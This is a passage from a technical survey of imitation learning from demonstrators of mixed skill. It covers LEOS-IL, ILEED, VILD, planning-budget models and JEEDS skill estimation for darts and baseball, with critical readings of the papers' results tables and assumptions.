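For example, suppose the initial guesses are 0.6 for Fay and 0.3 for Gus. Under these guesses, the formula can give Fay any probability from 36% (at f = 0) to 67% (at f = 1). Fay accounts for 80% of the lifting, which is above this range, so the network fits the data best by giving lifting a score of 1. She accounts for 20% of the dragging, which is below it, so dragging gets a score of 0. The program then counts 80% of Fay's pairs and 20% of Gus's as good, which are the correct values after one round.

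The guesses were wrong by up to 0.2 but put the two people in the right order. Lu and colleagues also found that shares wrong by that much only slightly increased the errors of a classifier trained on 50 collections. But Wu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision*, found that completely random shares worked badly if the program never corrected them.

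Pan and colleagues call their procedure "EM-style", after expectation-maximisation (EM). But it gives each pair a definite label instead of a probability, and EM's guarantee that the likelihood never falls doesn't carry over.

### Restarts, expert answers and clear-cut examples

From some random starts, the network becomes overconfident and the estimated shares collapse to nearly the same value for every demonstrator. LEOS-IL therefore restarts whenever the variance of the estimated shares is below 0.0005 (a standard deviation of about 0.02). In tests where the true shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the first start always passed. Where they ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, LEOS-IL needed between 3 and 10 starts on average, depending on the simulated robot. The true standard deviation in those tests was only about 0.03, so if the demonstrators had been somewhat more alike, even perfect estimates would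 have failed the check.

The program can also get good and poor the wrong way round. If it had started with 0.3 for Fay and 0.6 for Gus, lifting would have scored 0 and dragging 1, and the shares would have settled at 20% for Fay and 80% for Gus. This solution predicts the identities just as well. To choose between the two solutions, Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check the program's results for five pairs, and reverse all the scores and shares if most are wrong.

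One answer worked nearly as well as five. On the simulated four-legged robot Ant, the learned policy scored 5,434 with one answer and 6,085 with five when the shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and 5,810 and 5,932 with the low shares. Five answers are still safer if the program makes many mistakes. With the low shares on Ant, about 10% of the program's verdicts were wrong before any practice in the simulator, so a single randomly chosen pair would mislead the program about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a majority of five.

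ILEED needs no expert to identify good behaviour because it assumes that poor behaviour is random. Wu and colleagues instead need to know only which of two collections has more positive examples, so for demonstrations it might be enough to know that one particular person is better than another. That may be easier to find out than whether a single action was good, especially if the action is a set of forces on a robot's joints.

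A third problem remains even when good and poor are the right way round. We could call everything Fay does good and everything Gus does poor, with shares of 100% and 0%. This also predicts perfectly who did what, but the "good" policy would now drag the nut 20% of the time. Pan and colleagues exclude such solutions by assuming that the data contain some pairs that are certainly good and some that are certainly poor. Under the false explanation, lifting would be only 80% likely to be good and dragging only 80% likely to be poor, so the data would contain no such pairs.

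Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, studied a more general version of this condition. They require that neither kind of behaviour be a mixture containing the other. The shares can then be calculated from the highest and lowest probabilities that a perfect classifier would give. For Fay, these probabilities are 80% and 20%, which only shares of 0.8 and 0.2 can produce.

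The condition may fail for real novices, who do many things right. Suppose half of the poor policy's behaviour is identical to the good policy's and the other half is fumbling. Under the explanation that meets the condition, only the fumbling would count as poor, so Fay's share would be 90% and Gus's 60%. The good policy would still be identified correctly and the two people ranked in the right order, but their skill values would mean something different.

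### Practising in a simulator

LEOS-IL next trains a policy by reinforcement learning, with the reward

r(s, a) = −log(1 − f(s, a))

A score of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.7, a score of 0.9 gives 2.3, and a score of 0.99 gives 4.6. The reward depends on the pair, not the person, so the policy can learn from a novice's good move and ignore an expert's slip. VILD and fixed-skill ILEED instead mostly weight each person's demonstrations as a whole.

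The scores may be wrong in states that no demonstrator visited, so the program keeps updating the network while it trains the policy. It continues to train the network to predict identities, and it penalises high scores for the policy's own behaviour, which is clumsy at first. It also blends pairs from the policy with pairs it currently rates as good, and trains the network to give each blend an intermediate score. For instance, a blend of 70% demonstration and 30% policy should score 0.7.

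After each round, the program rescores all the demonstrations and takes the top fraction k as its new set of good pairs. It freezes the set once it barely changes between rounds. Freezing matters because the policy eventually becomes good, but the training still treats all its actions as poor. Without freezing, rewards on Ant fell from 6,085 to 2,130 when the shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and from 5,932 to 1,018 when they were low.

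Rescoring mattered mainly when the shares were low. In that test, only 52% of the pairs that the program initially classified as good on Ant were good. Practice and rescoring raised this to 98%. Without rescoring, the policy's reward fell by almost half, to 3,316.

### What the recovery theorem requires

Even with perfect scores, the policy that earns the most reward isn't necessarily the good policy. Suppose there is a single state, and the good policy takes actions A and B equally often. The poor policy takes A 10% of the time, B 40% and a third action 50%. If half of the data comes from the good policy, A scores 0.83 and earns a reward of 1.8, while B scores 0.56 and earns 0.8. The good policy earns 1.3 on average, but a policy that always takes A earns 1.8. The learner would therefore stop taking B, even if B is just as useful as A, because poor demonstrators take B more often than A.

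Pan and colleagues' theorem excludes such cases by assumption. It considers every policy π that the learner could adopt, and writes P(s, a) for how often π produces each pair. The good policy is the unique best one in the situations it visits if every such π satisfies

Σ P(s, a)²·r(s, a)/G(s, a) ≤ Σ G(s, a)·r(s, a)

where both sums run over the pairs that the good policy produces. The left side becomes large when a policy concentrates on a few high-scoring pairs. In the example, it is 3.6 for the policy that always takes A, and the right side is only 1.3. In a task with one state, this condition holds only if the good policy always takes the same action.

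The theorem also requires exact scores, a good policy that the learner can represent, and demonstrations that cover everything any available policy might do. Every score must also be below 1, because a score of 1 would earn an infinite reward. This conflicts with the earlier assumption that some pairs are certainly good, since their score would be exactly 1. The two requirements can hold together only in a weaker form, where scores come arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it.

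In their ICML 2026 abstract, Pan and colleagues announced guarantees of "optimal policy recovery and convergence". In the full paper, they claim recovery only under the conditions above and don't claim convergence, so the evidence for LEOS-IL is mainly experimental.

### Results on simulated robots

Pan and colleagues used four bodies from the MuJoCo simulator. As in their experiment described earlier, each of six demonstrators mixed actions from a fully trained policy with actions from an early, poor version of it, and supplied 5,000 state–action pairs. In the wide test, the demonstrators' shares of actions from the trained policy ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, so half of all the pairs were good. In the low test, the shares ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, so a tenth of the pairs were good.

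The team reran cloning and ILEED on the same data, choosing the most likely of ten fits for each. They also ran three methods that train in the simulator but don't use the demonstrators' identities: RIL, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), and WGAIL, a version of GAIL designed to give better demonstrations more weight. The table shows average rewards over the last five saved policies from each of five runs. The fifth column gives the best of the three simulator methods, and the last shows GAIL trained only on the pairs that were actually good.

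| Test and body | Cloning | ILEED | LEOS-IL | Best of RIL, GAIL and WGAIL | GAIL, good pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, Ant | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 1,744 | 5,660 |
| Wide, HalfCheetah | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 | 4,336 | 9,278 |
| Wide, Swimmer | 21 | 17 | 305 | 116 | 294 |
| Wide, Walker2d | 308 | 440 | 3,959 | 1,187 | 3,703 |
| Low, Ant | 1,473 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 1,440 | 5,542 |
| Low, HalfCheetah | 3,754 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 3,976 | 9,194 |
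| Low, Swimmer | 28 | 34 | 195 | 49 | 244 |
| Low, Walker2d | 437 | 605 | 2,962 | 1,140 | 3,533 |

LEOS-IL far outperformed every method that didn't know which pairs were good. In the wide test, it did about as well as GAIL trained on the good pairs alone. It sorted at least 99.9% of the pairs correctly in that test, so it had almost the same information as GAIL.

The low test was harder because knowing which demonstrator supplied a pair gave less information about its quality. The best demonstrator supplied 25% of the good pairs and the worst supplied 8%, compared with 30% and 3% in the wide test. The poor pairs came from all six demonstrators in nearly equal numbers. LEOS-IL still learned to walk well from data in which 90% of the pairs were poor, which is impressive.

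LEOS-IL did not always match the good policy. On HalfCheetah, the good policy earned 15,948 and the poor one 4,030, an average of about 10,000. LEOS-IL earned 8,751 in the wide test even though it had sorted nearly every pair correctly, so its shortfall must have come from the practice stage. GAIL had a similar shortfall when it learned from the good pairs alone.

### Why ILEED did so badly

ILEED scored about the same as cloning on Ant and worse than cloning on HalfCheetah in the wide test, where it earned less than half as much as even the poor policy. ILEED's model was wrong for these data because the poor policy's actions were not random noise around the good policy's. In the low test, the demonstrators mostly agreed on the poor policy's actions.

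But ILEED's final scores make it look worse than it was. Pan and colleagues also report the best policy that each offline method reached at any time during training, as judged by the true reward. By this measure, ILEED earned 3,546 on HalfCheetah in the wide test, slightly more than cloning's 3,353. On Swimmer, it reached 345, more than LEOS-IL's final average of 305 and about equal to the good policy's 340. Cloning reached 329. Both methods had found a good way to swim and then lost it as training continued. A user without access to the true reward wouldn't know when to stop, but the final Swimmer scores of 17 and 21 clearly don't show what the two methods could learn. (On Ant and Walker2d, the best ILEED policies still earned less than half as much as LEOS-IL in the wide test.)

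### How fair was the comparison?

LEOS-IL trained for three million steps in the simulator, while ILEED and cloning learned only from the recordings. This gave LEOS-IL a large advantage, but simulator training alone can't explain its results, because GAIL also trained there, with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, and did little better than cloning on Ant in the wide test. Simulator training helped when the method also identified which behaviour to imitate. VILD, which estimates skill and trains in a simulator, would have been a closer comparison, but Pan and colleagues did not test it.

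LEOS-IL also learned from the expert's answers which of the two groups of pairs was the good one. Without this very small amount of information, it could end up imitating the poor policy.

Pan and colleagues also gave LEOS-IL information that a real user would lack by setting k, the fraction of demonstrations to treat as good, to the true average share in each test. Setting k too high sharply reduced the reward. In the low test on Ant, the reward fell from 5,932 with k at the correct value of 0.1 to 3,663 at 0.15 and 1,757 at 0.2. The program's initial estimate of the average share was about 0.2, so a user who relied on it would have lost most of the benefit. Setting k too low did much less harm. In the wide test, where the true average was 0.5, the reward was still 5,404 with k at 0.1, so a cautious user could do well without knowing the share.

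The score's definition assumes that good and poor pairs are equally common, and this assumption mattered too. In the wide test on Ant, the user could have assumed that anywhere from 30% to 80% of pairs were good without harming the initial sorting. In the low test, assuming 40% made the program label every pair poor, and assuming 60% reduced its accuracy to 20%. Assuming 50% happened to work in both tests, but the program could not check this from the demonstrations.

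The data also matched LEOS-IL's assumptions exactly, because every demonstrator was a mixture of the same two policies. The researchers recorded the good and poor policies separately and then mixed the pairs, so none of the six demonstrators controlled a robot. A real person who makes a mistake has to act next from wherever the mistake has led, and may then do something that neither policy would. ILEED had a similar advantage in the grid worlds, where Beliaev and colleagues generated mistakes using ILEED's own guessing rule, but they also tested it on human demonstrations, while Pan and colleagues' experiments were all simulated.

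Human demonstrators would probably differ in style as well as skill. Suppose Fay has a bad habit that nobody else has, such as bumping the rod before releasing the nut. Every record of the bump comes from Fay, and the formula gives Fay a probability of at most 80%, at a score of 1, so the network would learn to score the bump as certainly good. A clever shortcut that only Gus used would get a score of 0 for the same reason. Checking five randomly chosen pairs would probably not reveal either mistake, and reversing all the scores would not fix them.

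## Skill as planning effort and as precision of execution

Most of the models so far describe how often a person makes mistakes, but not why. A chess player who looks only one move ahead may fall for the same trap every time. A darts player can lose points by aiming at the wrong part of the board, or by aiming well and missing. Two groups of researchers have modeled such causes, so that the skill number measures how far ahead someone plans or how accurately they throw.

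### Stopping too soon

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) assumes that everyone in a group wants the same thing and plans in the same way, but that people stop planning after different numbers of steps. This number, called an inference budget, is hidden, so the program estimates it together with the reward.

Suppose a maze has an exit with a reward of 10 four steps to the left and an exit with a reward of 4 two steps to the right, with no penalty for walking. Someone who looks three steps ahead finds only the smaller reward and always goes right, but would always go left if the better exit were one step closer.

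The Boltzmann rule can't produce this behaviour. Left is worth 6 more than right in both mazes, so the rule gives left the same probability in both, and that probability is at least 50%. With equal numbers of records from the two mazes, the person went left half the time, so the best-fitting β is 0, and the model would treat a fully predictable person as choosing at random. Assuming perfect planning doesn't work either, because no fixed pair of rewards makes both choices optimal.

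Jacob and colleagues use a similar example and point out that knowing the budget would also let us help the person. This person needs only a hint at the start to go left.

### Summing over budgets

People don't think equally hard about every decision, so the model gives each person i a probability distribution over budgets, with parameters ηᵢ. The probability of an action is then a weighted sum over all the possible budgets b:

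P(a | s, i) = Σ p(b | ηᵢ)·π(a | s, θ, b)

Here π(a | s, θ, b) is the probability that a planner with reward parameters θ takes action a after planning for b steps. The program fits θ and the η's together by maximum likelihood.

Someone who looks three steps ahead 70% of the time and five steps ahead otherwise will go left in the harder maze with probability 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Conversely, if a person went left on three visits out of ten, the best fit puts 30% of the probability on budgets of four steps or more. We can't tell from these visits whether the longer budget is four steps or twenty, because both are long enough to find the better exit.

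*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the task affects estimates of a planner's horizon. The simulated planners looked one, two or three steps ahead in a tree of hidden rewards. With trees two levels deep, five recorded trials identified the right horizon a third of the time, the same as guessing. With trees six levels deep, the figure was 72%, even though the program knew everything else about the planner.

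The sum requires the planner's answer for every budget. A planner that looks twenty steps ahead first looks one step ahead, then two, and so on, so the program can save the answer at each stage. Trying all twenty budgets therefore takes about as much computation as trying the largest. This works for any "anytime" algorithm, meaning one that can stop at any point and still give a usable answer.

### Mazes, colours and chess

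Jacob and colleagues first generated paths through mazes from five simulated agents, with search budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. Each maze had five exits with hidden rewards. The agents used a formula to estimate the value of the places where their search stopped, and the fitting program included this formula. The program recovered the budgets almost perfectly, but the Boltzmann β's it fitted to the same agents did not differ significantly.

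The researchers then used human data from a game in which a speaker sees three colours and describes one of them, and a listener has to pick it out. Here the budget is the number of steps of reasoning about the other player. A speaker with a budget of zero describes the colour as if it were alone. A speaker with a budget of one might call a purple patch "blue", because the listener would take "purple" to mean one of the other patches. The data contained 46,994 rounds from 948 games.

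For chess, the planner was Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations, and the budget was the number of positions it added to the tree. The team first trained the evaluation of positions on about six million moves, then fitted only the budgets to 50,000 others, so they treated the values as known when estimating skill. They compared this model with one that fitted how strongly the search favours moves that look natural at first sight, but not with a Boltzmann model.

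The table gives the percentage of each model's predictions that were right. The programs fitted a separate distribution to each group of players or games.

| Prediction and grouping | No planning | Fitted alternative | Fitted budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze move, by agent | 5 | 20 | 44 |
| Speaker's colour, by skill | 83.3 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Speaker's colour, by difficulty | 83.3 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
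| Listener's choice, by skill | 80.4 | 82.3 | 83.1 |
| Listener's choice, by difficulty | 80.4 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| Chess move, by player's rating | 42.06 | 43.77 | 44.17 |
| Chess move, by opponent's rating | 42.06 | 43.84 | 44.17 |
| Chess move, by time allowed | 42.06 | 43.61 | 44.15 |

The budget model won by a wide margin only in the maze, where its own planner had generated the data. Even there the comparison was a weak test, since random guessing among four directions would be right about 25% of the time. With human data the differences were small, and the Boltzmann model did better when the colour games were grouped by difficulty. In chess, the lead of 0.4 percentage points for players grouped by rating amounts to about 50 of the 12,040 test moves.

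The fitted budgets rose with skill. Jacob and colleagues divided the pairs of players in the colour game into six groups by how often they won. The fitted budget was always zero in the weakest group, while the stronger groups were fitted as mixtures of literal speakers and speakers who reasoned about the listener. In chess, the budgets increased across three rating bands, the lowest being 800–1,000 and the highest 2,000–2,200. But the researchers report no correlation coefficient and fitted one distribution per group, so we can't tell how well a budget would measure one person's skill.

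### Ability, effort and attention

A budget also depends on circumstances. The chess budgets rose when players had more time or faced a stronger opponent. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) also measured the effect of time. When players were critically short of time, a model that ignored the clock played better than they did by about 0.15 pawns per move, while the play of a model that used the clock differed from theirs by only about 0.01. If one demonstrator always plays fast games and another always plays slow ones, a difference in their budgets may not reflect a difference in ability.

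Planning is also only part of skill. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a model to each player separately to estimate planning depth, how often the player overlooked features of the board, and how well the player judged positions.

Thirty people played five sessions and gained an average of 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The researchers attributed a gain of 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, and a loss of about 7 to slightly worse judgement of positions. In another experiment, players planned further ahead when they had more time per move, but they played no better. They also overlooked more features at the longest time limit, which may have cancelled out the benefit of planning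 further ahead.

Two equally strong players may therefore have different weaknesses. *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* reports that, in players aged 8 to 25, judgement of positions improved rapidly from early to mid-adolescence and planning depth increased later. If a model assumes that players differ only in their planning budget, a young player's poor judgement could look like shallow planning.

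Deeper planning does not always accompany stronger play either. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports that language models plan less far ahead than people do in the same game, and that the models that considered more first moves relative to their planning depth tended to win more often.

### Aiming and throwing

*Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains* (Archibald and Nieves-Rivera, 2024) separates two reasons for a low score at darts. Execution skill is σ, the standard deviation of a player's throws around the point they aim at, so a smaller σ is better. Decision skill is λ, which plays the role of β in a Boltzmann rule for choosing where to aim. The method has data on where each dart lands, but not on where the player was aiming.

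Let V(t, σ) be the average score from aiming at t with a throwing error of σ. The probability P(t | σ, λ) of choosing target t follows the Boltzmann rule with V as the value. V depends on σ because a narrow high-scoring strip between two low-scoring ones is a good target only if the throwing error is small.

The method, called JEEDS, starts with a grid of possible pairs of σ and λ, all equally probable. After each dart, it updates the probability of every pair:

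new P(σ, λ) ∝ old P(σ, λ) · Σ P(t | σ, λ)·N(x; t, σ²)

Here x is where the dart landed, N is the Gaussian density, and the sum runs over every target the player might have chosen.

Suppose there are two targets, 10 cm apart on a line, worth 2 and 1 on average to anyone who aims at them, and a dart lands exactly on the worse one. The player may have a steady hand (σ = 1 cm) but choose carelessly (λ = 1). Such a player aims at the worse target 27% of the time, and the density at the centre of the bell curve is 0.40, so the likelihood of the throw is 0.107. Alternatively, the player may always choose the better target but have a shaky hand (σ = 5 cm), and have missed by 10 cm. The density there is only 0.011, so careless choice explains the throw about ten times as well. If the next dart lands exactly on the better target, the ratio for both throws together rises to about 36, because a shaky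 player would rarely hit either target so precisely.

If the program assumes that every player chooses targets well, it counts a careless player's badly chosen targets as bad throws and greatly overestimates how shaky the player's hand is.

### How much the assumption of good aim costs

Archibald and Nieves-Rivera tested this with simulated players on a dartboard whose numbers were shuffled before every throw. The players' σ ranged from 3 to 150.5 mm. Some always chose the best target, some followed the Boltzmann rule, and some switched between the best target and random ones. "Deceptive" players gave up a fixed share of the possible score and aimed as far as they could from the best target.

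The table gives the root-mean-square error, in millimetres, of each method's estimate of σ after 1,000 throws. The "scores" method finds the σ at which a player with perfect aim would earn the observed average score. The "landing points" method assumes that 99% of throws are aimed at targets that would be best for some level of accuracy. The methods in the last two columns estimate both skills. One keeps a separate list of probabilities for each skill, and the other is JEEDS.

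| Players' aim | Scores | Landing points | Separate lists | JEEDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always best | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Boltzmann | 26 | 31 | 26 | 6 |
| Best or random | 20 | 26 | 26 | 7 |
| Deceptive | 26 | 48 | 19 | 15 |

If the players were spread evenly over the range of σ, always answering with the middle of the range would give an error of about 43 mm. JEEDS did far better, even for players who chose targets in a way its model doesn't describe. A dart far from any good target means that either the aim or the throw was bad. The separate lists did badly because they can't represent this either-or relationship, which a grid of pairs can.

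When players always chose the best target, the landing-points method was the most accurate for roughly the first 100 throws, because JEEDS needed data to infer that they were choosing well. When players chose badly, the error of JEEDS kept falling towards zero with more throws, while the methods that assumed good choices still had large errors after 1,000 throws.

Decision skill was much harder to estimate. On the scale used, 0% means aiming at random and 100% means always choosing the best target. For the Boltzmann players, the typical error of JEEDS after 1,000 throws was 35 percentage points, which is worse than the 29 points that always answering 50% would give if players were spread evenly over the scale. The estimates were good when σ was close to zero, but above about 100 mm they did not even rank players correctly. A large σ obscures where the player was aiming and also makes many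 targets about equally good.

In a longer game, where players start with 201 points and must reach exactly zero, the typical error was only 9 points. For this game, the value of every throw at every score was calculated in advance for each possible σ.

JEEDS requires the user to supply the value of every landing point. It assumes that throwing errors are centred on the target, equally large in all directions, and the same for every target. It also assumes that players know their own accuracy and that their skills don't change. This lets it estimate σ in millimetres, without the ambiguity of scale that affects ILEED and IRLEED. But even with every value given, 1,000 throws were often too few to measure how well a player chooses targets, and estimating β is harder when the reward is also unknown.

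### Baseball pitchers

Archibald and Nieves-Rivera also applied their methods to 20 Major League Baseball pitchers: the ten with the fewest walks per inning in 2021 and the ten with the most. A pitcher gives up a walk by missing the strike zone too often, so walks are a rough sign of poor accuracy. The methods used between 80 and 1,000 fastballs of each type per pitcher. Nobody recorded where the pitchers were aiming, and a separate model trained on baseball data provided the value of each location.

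JEEDS separated the groups perfectly. Its estimates of σ were 0.64 to 0.73 feet for the accurate group and 0.75 to 0.97 feet for the wild group, although it used no information about walks. The scores method also made no errors, while the landing-points method misclassified two pitchers from each group. This is an easy test, however, because it leaves out all the pitchers between the two extremes.

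The estimates of decision skill are harder to believe. The six highest values of λ all belonged to pitchers in the wild group. Pitchers with poor control may choose their targets more carefully, but the model may also be attributing too much of their scatter to poor execution and too little to poor choice of target. The differences were also small, with all 20 pitchers scoring between 86% and 98.5% on the 0–100% scale.

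### Skill that changes over time

People get tired, improve with practice, and may make larger errors in one direction than another. *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (Nieves-Rivera and Archibald, 2024) drops the assumptions that skill is constant and that errors are equally large in all directions. Its program keeps 1,000 guesses, called particles, each of which specifies λ, the horizontal and vertical spread of the throws, and the correlation between them. After each throw, the program gives more weight to the particles that made the throw more probable. It also shifts every particle slightly so that the estimate can follow a change in skill. From time to time, it copies the heavier particles, drops most of the lighter ones and adds some random new ones.

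The researchers compared the estimated and true patterns of error after 100 throws using the Jeffreys divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. The particle method averaged between 1 and 2, about as bad as misjudging the spread of a circular pattern by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9. JEEDS averaged between 9 and 15, equivalent to a factor of 3.3 to 4.1. The two methods did about equally well for the 14% of players whose errors were nearly circular.

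When a player's accuracy changed suddenly, the particle method recovered quickly, but JEEDS never fully recovered. Gradual change was harder, and the particle method's divergence rose above 5 and was still rising at the end, though it stayed below that of JEEDS.

The two methods gave very different estimates for real pitchers. For Tucker Davidson, who gave up many walks, the particle method's estimate implied that 95% of fastballs aimed at the middle of the strike zone would land inside it, while the JEEDS estimate implied 47%. The true figure is unknown. The study covered only six pitchers, three with few walks and three with many. The particle method estimated a larger average spread for the pitchers with many walks, but only because of one of them, Jake Diekman.

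### What the skill number predicts

A noise parameter predicts how often someone will make mistakes in similar situations, while a planning budget also predicts which problems they will get wrong. Suppose two chess players each miss the best move in 30% of positions. The first misses it whenever finding it takes more than three moves of planning, and the second misses it at random. On two-move puzzles, we should expect the first player to make no mistakes and the second to miss 30% again. We should also trust the first player's demonstrations completely in simple positions and ignore them in those that need more than three moves of planning. ILEED could learn this pattern if skill varied with the state, but it would need records from both kinds of position.

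Some evidence suggests that such estimates carry over to new tasks. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted their model to 40 people's games, then used it to predict the same people's answers to different questions about the game. Its predictions of which of two moves a person would prefer were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its evaluations of positions had an average correlation of 0.38 with people's own.

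Applying a planning depth measured in one game to a different game is riskier. In four-in-a-row, the best-fitting depth was four to six moves. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) reports that in unfamiliar games, a model that looked one step ahead fitted people slightly better than one that looked three steps ahead. The models differ in other ways too, but a depth measured in a familiar game may well be too high for a new one.

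Two darts players with the same average score can deserve different ratings. Say Hana chooses targets well but has a shaky hand, while Ivo has a steady hand but chooses badly. If a new board has one large and obviously valuable target, Ivo should win. Hana's judgement is more useful for teaching a robot with a precise arm, but the robot shouldn't just copy her targets, because she may avoid a narrow strip that it could hit every time. The robot should work out the best target for its own accuracy, which requires knowing what each part of the board is worth.

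JEEDS is given the reward, so a robot with the same information wouldn't need demonstrations to find the best target. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera suggest the reverse problem as future work, in which the program is given a person's skill at aiming and throwing and must estimate the reward.

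## How accurate the recovered skill estimates are

Skill estimates can be right about the order of the demonstrators, their relative skill or their absolute skill, and a method can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara follow the good policy 90%, 40% and 20% of the time. Estimates of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 rank them correctly, which is enough for choosing whom to ask for more demonstrations. But a program that weighted the data by these estimates would give Cara's demonstrations almost as much weight as Ann's. Estimates of 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10 are far too low, but they would work for weighting because each is half the true value. A manager deciding whether Ben can operate the robot alone needs the true value of 0.40.

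Absolute skill values are the hardest to recover because models such as ILEED determine skills only up to a common factor. Each fit has its own scale, so if two warehouses fit separate models to their own operators, a skill of 0.6 in one may not mean the same as 0.6 in the other. Weighting demonstrators by skill requires less accurate estimates, although the direction of the error matters. In the experiments in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for example, it was safer to set β slightly too low than too high.

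The usual check is parameter recovery, in which researchers generate demonstrations from known skill values, fit the model and compare the results.

### VILD's ten noise levels

Tangkaratt and colleagues compared VILD's estimated variances with the true ones for their ten simulated demonstrators, whose noise had standard deviations from 0.01 to 1. VILD ranked all ten correctly. The wide range made some of them easy to rank, since the largest variance was 10,000 times the smallest, but five had standard deviations between 0.6 and 1 and were harder to tell apart. The estimated variances were also close to the true ones, except for the least skilled demonstrators.

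Tangkaratt and colleagues suggest that low skill is harder to estimate because bad demonstrations differ so much from one another. A shortage of data is a less likely cause, since a thousand actions would usually determine a demonstrator's variance to within about 5% if the intended actions were known. But VILD has to infer the intended actions using the learned reward, which is least reliable in positions that the skilled demonstrators never got into. The clumsiest Ant demonstrator, which earned −203 compared with 3,985 for the best one, probably spent much of its time in such positions.

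Accurate skill estimates did not guarantee a good policy. Sampling mostly from skilled demonstrators barely changed the estimated variances but more than doubled the policy's reward on HalfCheetah.

The noise in this test was Gaussian with a constant variance, as VILD assumes. In the other set of demonstrations, where errors grew over time and with the size of the action, the researchers evaluated only the policies. Because VILD with skilled-first sampling still performed well, they suggest that the wrong noise model did little damage to the skill estimates. They could have checked the estimated skill ranking directly, since they had set each demonstrator's noise level.

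### ILEED's chess bands

Beliaev and colleagues compared ILEED's skill estimates with the ratings of the five groups of Lichess players described earlier. From the lowest-rated fifth to the highest, the estimates were 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329. This is the right order, which a random ranking would have a 1 in 120 chance of producing. The data came from real games, so the result doesn't depend on demonstrators following ILEED's own guessing rule.

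The differences are harder to trust. The top two groups are only 0.0001 apart, and the researchers give no margin of error, so we can't tell whether that gap is real. They note that a few percentage points of accuracy can correspond to a large difference in rating, and they draw conclusions only from the order.

Taken literally, a skill of 0.92 means that the weakest players follow the shared policy 92% of the time and otherwise move at random. This doesn't mean they play well, because the shared policy loses about three pawns per move. The network was small and may not have learned the strongest players' best moves. Those moves would then look random, which could explain why the highest skill estimates are nearly tied.

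Each group also pooled the moves of many players, so the test did not estimate any individual's skill. A group's average can be right even if estimates for its members would be far off. Lichess gives every player a rating, so a test on individuals would have been possible.

### ILEED's simulated rankings

Beliaev and colleagues also tested ILEED's rankings in the Obstacles grid world, with two groups of demonstrators that had the same average skill. In the group whose skills ranged from 0.05 to 0.95, ILEED's ranking loss was 0.00 and its policy earned 0.86. In the group with the narrower range, 0.15 to 0.85, the ranking loss was 0.27 and the policy earned 0.73. If ranking loss has its usual meaning, the fraction of pairs in the wrong order, ILEED got about 12 of the 45 pairs wrong in the second group, while random guessing would get about half wrong.

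The researchers conclude that better rankings go with better policies. They explain the difference by arguing that a narrower range makes people harder to rank. But 0.15 to 0.85 is still a wide range. With ten evenly spaced demonstrators, neighbours would be 0.08 apart instead of 0.10, which hardly seems enough to turn a perfect ranking into a poor one. Perhaps some of the fits stopped at bad local optima, which would have harmed both the policy and the ranking. Since these demonstrators followed ILEED's own model, the errors can't be due to a wrong model of mistakes.

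Beliaev and colleagues write that they recover "accurate estimates of the ground-truth expertise levels", but their two tests cover only overall skill and show at most that the estimates rank the demonstrators correctly. For skill that varies by state, they acknowledge that they "have yet to analyze the relationship" between the estimates and the truth. They could have done so in the experiment with three specialists in three rooms, because they had set every demonstrator's skill in every room, but they scored only the policies.

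Beliaev and Pedarsani likewise report no test of IRLEED's β estimates against the true values, although they sampled those values themselves. They did compare rewards in one gridworld, where flawed demonstrators had visited one corner too often. The standard method gave that corner too much reward, and IRLEED largely corrected the mistake. This is encouraging evidence that IRLEED's reward estimates are accurate, but little evidence that its β estimates are, because many combinations of β and personal error can fit the same behaviour.

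### LEOS-IL's shares

Pan and colleagues published the most detailed test. They measured error as the average absolute difference between the true and estimated shares across the six demonstrators. In the wide test, where the true shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the error was below 0.004 on all five simulated bodies, including Hopper, which appears only in the tests of skill. On HalfCheetah the error was 0.00002, equivalent to one tenth of a state–action pair out of each demonstrator's 5,000.

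The low test went much less well. The table shows the true shares and the average estimates over five runs.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.130 | 0.150 | |
| Swimmer | 0.077 | 0.100 | 0.118 | 0.139 | 0.158 | 0.177 | 0.028 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.127 | 0.146 | 0.167 | 0.190 | 0.037 |
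| Ant | 0.148 | 0.170 | 0.187 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 | 0.097 |
| Hopper | 0.156 | 0.176 | 0.195 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.257 | 0.105 |
| Walker2d | 0.179 | 0.206 | 0.219 | 0.248 | 0.263 | 0.287 | 0.134 |

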